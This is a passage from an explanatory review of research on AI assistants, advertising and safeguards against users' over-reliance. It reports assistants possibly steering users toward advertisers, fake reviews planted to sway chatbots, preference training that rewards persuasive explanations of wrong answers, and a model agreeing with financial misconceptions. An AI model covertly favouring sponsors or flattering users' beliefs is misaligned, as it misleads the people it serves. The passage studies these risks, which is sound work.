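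An assistant's conversational skill can make adverts more effective without changing its advice. If it asks about a traveller's companions and she mentions her father's bad knees, an advert for a hotel with a lift could appear below the answer. She might be glad to see it, but she gave that information to get advice, and it also helped someone sell her a room.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", without giving figures. The result may mean people don't mind the adverts, but it isn't evidence that their choices are unaffected. In the stock experiment by Rahman and colleagues, tailored arguments changed people's rankings without detectably changing their trust in the assistant.

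Outsiders also can't fully check the separation between adverts and answers. Francesco Salvi, who led the e-book experiment, told Swissinfo (*Swiss shoppers trust chatbots. Should they?*) that it is hard to trust a chatbot not to try to manipulate users without a structural separation and outside auditors who can inspect the model. From January, EU rules will require OpenAI to publish a register of adverts, with the advertiser, dates, targeting and reach of each, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT mostrará publicidad al crear imágenes* (2026). The register will show which companies advertised to whom, but not whether ChatGPT recommended those companies more often.

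Researchers could partly test OpenAI's claim themselves. Users on the free plan can turn adverts off in return for lower usage limits, so researchers could ask the same shopping questions with adverts on and off and count how often ChatGPT recommends the advertised brands. A consistent difference would be evidence against the claim. No difference would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a model trained to favour advertisers might do so even with adverts off.

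Companies can also try to influence chatbots' answers without buying adverts. Swissinfo describes businesses adapting their websites and seeking favourable reviews so that chatbots will recommend them. Consumer groups warn that some businesses could post fake reviews for chatbots to find. A chatbot could then steer users towards a product even if its operator gained nothing from the sale and didn't know it was happening.

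The adverts may become more conversational. Users can already message some advertisers through an advert, and Digiday's *OpenAI looks beyond a single ad format* reports that OpenAI has listed jobs for engineers to work on conversational and interactive formats. An advert that asks users about their needs and answers their objections would be much closer to the persuasive assistants in the experiments, even if it appeared in a separate, labelled box.

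## Tests of safeguards against misplaced reliance

Users can't inspect how a company keeps adverts out of its assistant's answers, so some researchers look for ways to help users judge the answers themselves. A good safeguard makes people accept wrong advice less often without making them reject right advice more often. Few of the safeguards in earlier sections met that standard. Liao and Sundar tried their verification button only on false answers, sponsorship labels barely changed which e-books people chose, and people given feedback on accuracy learned how often an adviser was right but not how to spot its errors.

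### Warnings, highlights and hints

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three safeguards. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong, and answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Another group's advice had red highlighting on the words the model had generated with the least confidence. A third group got an argument that implied the answer without stating it, and a fourth got ordinary advice.

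The researchers looked at cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, and calculated

$$\text{appropriate reliance ratio} = \frac{\text{share of right advice accepted}}{\text{share of wrong advice accepted}}$$

We can calculate this ratio for all the advice that Ana and Ben received in the first section. Ben's ratio is 1 both before and after his assistant became more pleasant, because he can't tell right advice from wrong. Ana's falls from 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 to 0.975 / 0.60 = 1.6.

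On the logic questions, only the reminder significantly raised the ratio, and it reduced both kinds of mistake. Highlighting and implied answers made people reject more wrong advice, but seem to have made them reject more right advice too. On the jars, no safeguard improved the ratio.

The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That seems to understate the reminder's effect a little, since it did change behaviour. But participants saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect people to ignore a permanent warning eventually. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a warning icon made no difference.

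A higher ratio also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Suppose people accept 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, a ratio of 2, and a safeguard cuts these rates to 30% and 10%, a ratio of 3. If the assistant is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, correct decisions fall from 76 to 42.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers included an explanation, some three links to sources, some both and some neither.

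| Format of the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only an answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation worked as a safeguard, reducing acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points while acceptance of right answers rose by 6. The rise was not statistically significant by itself, but sources clearly affected right and wrong answers differently.

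Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how accurate the assistant is. If it is right on a share *a* of questions, the percentage of correct final answers is

$$\text{sources only: } 73.4\,a + 31.8\,(1-a) \qquad \text{both: } 79.9\,a + 23.1\,(1-a)$$

Giving both is better when *a* is above 0.57, and a good assistant should exceed that on most factual questions. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the threshold rises to 0.87.

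Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, which limited how much the sources could help. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The links also led to real and mostly accurate pages, whereas links to invented or irrelevant pages could increase misplaced reliance by making an answer seem more credible than it is.

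Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta put the share of South Americans who live in Brazil at more than two thirds, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with such a contradiction, compared with 83% of those with a consistent explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions for users. However, the contradictions were unplanned and appeared in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

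### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

The safeguards above treat all users alike, but some may need encouragement to consider good advice and others a reason to doubt bad advice. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) adapted the AI's help to each user's trust. Lay participants answered school science questions, and doctors chose diagnoses for imaginary patients. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence level, and then gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

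These ratings predicted what people did on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The adaptive version therefore added a supporting explanation when trust was below 5, and a counter-explanation, giving reasons why the AI might be wrong, when trust was above 8. When trust was low, supporting explanations cut the sum of the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections by 9% to 38% and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%, depending on the task. When trust was high, counter-explanations cut the sum by 19% to 36% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Since the sum fell, the safeguard didn't simply replace one kind of mistake with the other.

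Most of these experiments used a simulated AI. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried the method with a real model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the science questions.

| When the user and the AI disagreed | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust: right advice rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High trust: wrong advice accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Low or high trust: correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

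These figures leave out problems where trust was moderate or where the person and the AI agreed from the start, so the gains over a whole session were smaller. Each group also had only 20 or 30 people.

Timing seems to matter. Supporting explanations on every problem made the doctors less accurate than no explanations, perhaps because people also saw many plausible explanations for wrong answers. But people who got a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the pause may explain part of the benefit. A separate test found that a 10-second pause reduced overreliance when trust was high, even without a counter-explanation. When trust was low, a 10-second message saying that the AI was thinking didn't help. (It was also untrue, which seems a poor way to earn trust.)

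An ordinary assistant would have to find out how much the user trusts it. The researchers tried to estimate trust from the AI's recent accuracy and similar records, but their best method had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings, and none could reliably detect moments of low or high trust. An assistant could ask, but few users would want to rate it after every answer. High trust can also be justified. A user who gives 9 out of 10 to an assistant that is nearly always right has little need for counter-explanations, which might lead her to reject good advice.

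A company could also misuse an accurate estimate of a user's trust, for example by promoting a sponsored product only when the user is least likely to question it. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using their method to manipulate people and want assistants to disclose that they are tracking trust.

### Assistants that prompt reflection

An assistant can ask users for their reasons instead of giving them better ones. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, tested this on 3,793 adults in the UK and the US (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). One group had no assistant, one could click to consult an assistant based on Google's Gemini, and one had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth group also had to send a message, but its assistant held back the answer and asked questions such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?"

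Participants faced scenarios that usually trigger known biases. In one, they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then heard about a better room that was free. What they had already paid shouldn't matter, but more people stuck with the hotel if they had paid £300 than if they had paid £30. The table shows the size of each bias, so smaller numbers are generally better. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group with no assistant.

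| Bias and how BIT measured it | No assistant | Optional | Compulsory | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs: extra people keeping the hotel after paying more | 29 points | 23 | 16* | 24 |
| Outcome bias: extra people choosing a less reliable route after one unlucky trip | 32 points | 26 | 10* | 25 |
| Anchoring: rise in the typical guess for daily US births after seeing the number 50,000 instead of 100 | 24,000 | 10,000* | 2,000* | 20,000 |
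| Decoy: fall in the share choosing a cheap subscription when a pointless third option appears | 10 points | 18* | 30* | 17 |
| Trolley problem: gap between approving of diverting a train and of pushing a man, to save five people | 71 points | 66 | 67 | 56* |

The compulsory assistant greatly reduced three biases but tripled the decoy effect. Its advice on the subscriptions was incoherent, because it warned that the third option was there to push people towards the most expensive one, then called the most expensive one the logical choice. People seem to have followed the assistant whether its advice was good or bad, as Ben does. The reduction in anchoring is probably weak evidence about their judgement too, because the assistant could tell them that about 9,900 babies are born in the US each day.

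The reflective assistant made a significant difference only on the trolley problem. Whether a smaller gap is better there is debatable, because many philosophers think that pushing a man to his death is worse than diverting a train. When BIT removed the assistants and gave everyone new scenarios about sunk costs and decoys, the four groups did equally well, so there was no sign that anyone had learned to avoid these biases.

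Many people also dropped out. Of those with no assistant, 94% finished, compared with 83% of those with the optional assistant, 70% with the compulsory one and 65% with the reflective one. BIT calculates that under worst-case assumptions about the people who left, some of the results could shrink substantially or reverse.

More specific questions may work better. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) found that people were better at judging whether statements were logically sound when an AI framed its explanation as a question than when it stated the explanation.

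Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, compared two kinds of question. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts, significantly fewer than the "what if" group but not significantly fewer than the group with no questions. Its raw accuracy was also the highest, but after statistical adjustment for differences between people and tasks, it was less accurate than the group with no questions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that either kind of question helps.

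Experts may find such questions too obvious. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) showed six spine specialists a tool that adds questions to its predictions about treatments for back pain. The specialists mostly doubted that the questions would help them, because they already considered things like previous surgery. They thought the questions might help novices, or serve as reminders at the end of a long day. The researchers didn't test whether the questions improved decisions.

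Another approach is to predict what the user is likely to get wrong and explain that. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 628 people. The AI explained how its choice differed from the one a person would probably make. People who saw these explanations improved more at making decisions on their own than people who saw explanations that only justified the AI's choice, and they were no less accurate while using the AI. BIT's reflective assistant produced no such lasting benefit, perhaps because it asked general questions instead of addressing a particular mistake.

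### Advisers that challenge the user

An assistant can also argue directly against a mistaken belief. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) asked people how strongly they agreed with ten common financial misconceptions, on a scale from −100 to 100, then focused on the one each person believed most strongly. The main experiment had four groups. The first talked to a version of GPT-4o that was given arguments from finance professors and told to correct the belief. The second talked to a version that only discussed the belief, the third wrote down reasons for holding it, and the fourth did an unrelated task.

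Belief in the misconception fell by 49 points more after talking with the correcting assistant than after the unrelated task. Discussing the belief with the other assistant had no average effect, but it made some people more certain. Belief strengthened by at least 5 points in 27.6% of that group, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task and about 20% after writing down reasons. Ross and colleagues suggest that an assistant may make a belief seem reasonable by discussing it without objecting. GPT-4o also didn't consistently reject the misconceptions, and on average agreed with several of them.

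In a separate experiment, the correction was still detectable ten days later. The researchers measured only beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants changed their investments. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because they excluded 24% of the group with the correcting assistant, partly for sending too few relevant messages, but only 1% of the group whose assistant just discussed the belief. If the excluded people were the least interested in changing their minds, leaving them out would make the correcting assistant look more effective than it was. It was also the only assistant to hold a conversation of several turns, so the extra discussion may explain some of the effect.

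Every belief in these experiments was a misconception, so they don't show whether such an adviser would also talk people out of true beliefs. The advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments often did. The safety of an adviser that challenges users therefore depends on how reliably it can identify false beliefs. Ross and colleagues dealt with this by supplying expert arguments on ten known misconceptions, which is harder to do for any topic a user might raise.

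Challenging users might also make them less open. *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, Zaino's article for MIT, describes another study by Eric So and colleagues, in which people considered human advisers more competent than AI but feared their judgement of embarrassing mistakes such as frivolous spending. If challenging users makes an AI adviser seem judgemental too, they may leave out facts it needs to give good advice.

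### Why ratings work against safeguards

People often prefer the less protective design. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although the questions about assumptions led to fewer wrong acceptances. Ghosh and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and others, in which people often found the designs that reduced overreliance the most to be frustrating or cumbersome.

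Kim and colleagues' results show how this could affect training. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well Theta had justified each answer. Answers with an explanation but no sources scored 5.5 whether they were right or wrong. Answers with sources but no explanation scored 4.5 when right and 3.9 when wrong. A developer who chose between these formats by rating would pick explanations without sources, although that format led people to accept the most wrong answers. Adding an explanation to answers with sources raised their ratings, but it also raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68% to 77%. Kim and colleagues think training on human preferences is a likely reason assistants explain themselves by default.

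Safeguards can be popular with users. Kim and colleagues' participants rated answers with both sources and explanations highest on average, and these answers also improved on the bare answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. In another experiment by Ross and colleagues, people felt more intellectually challenged by arguments pitched at their own level of financial knowledge than by more advanced ones, but found them just as convincing. Arguments pitched below their level were less popular and changed their beliefs less.

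Developers could avoid the conflict by rewarding the model for the results of a decision instead of the user's immediate reaction, as Liang and colleagues did with their shopping assistant. They could also build a safeguard into the interface, where training the model can't remove it. But a company that judges its interface by satisfaction or time spent may still drop the safeguard. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a guide for designers, warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and recommends testing them with a product's actual users. Such a test would need to include some wrong answers from the assistant.

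### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act addresses both overreliance and manipulation, but it probably doesn't cover most ordinary steering of users' choices. Article 14, which Fischer and colleagues cite, requires that the people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on them. This covers some uses in areas such as medicine and credit, but not a typical shopping assistant. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if the techniques appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that talks a reader into buying a sponsored novel would hardly meet those conditions, even if it hid its motive, but one that deceived people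 into putting their savings into an unsuitable product might. EU consumer law is stricter in some respects, since it bans hidden advertising and misleading omissions without requiring significant harm. But a shop could comply by labelling its sponsored products and avoiding misleading statements, and still have its assistant argue for those products as persuasively as possible.
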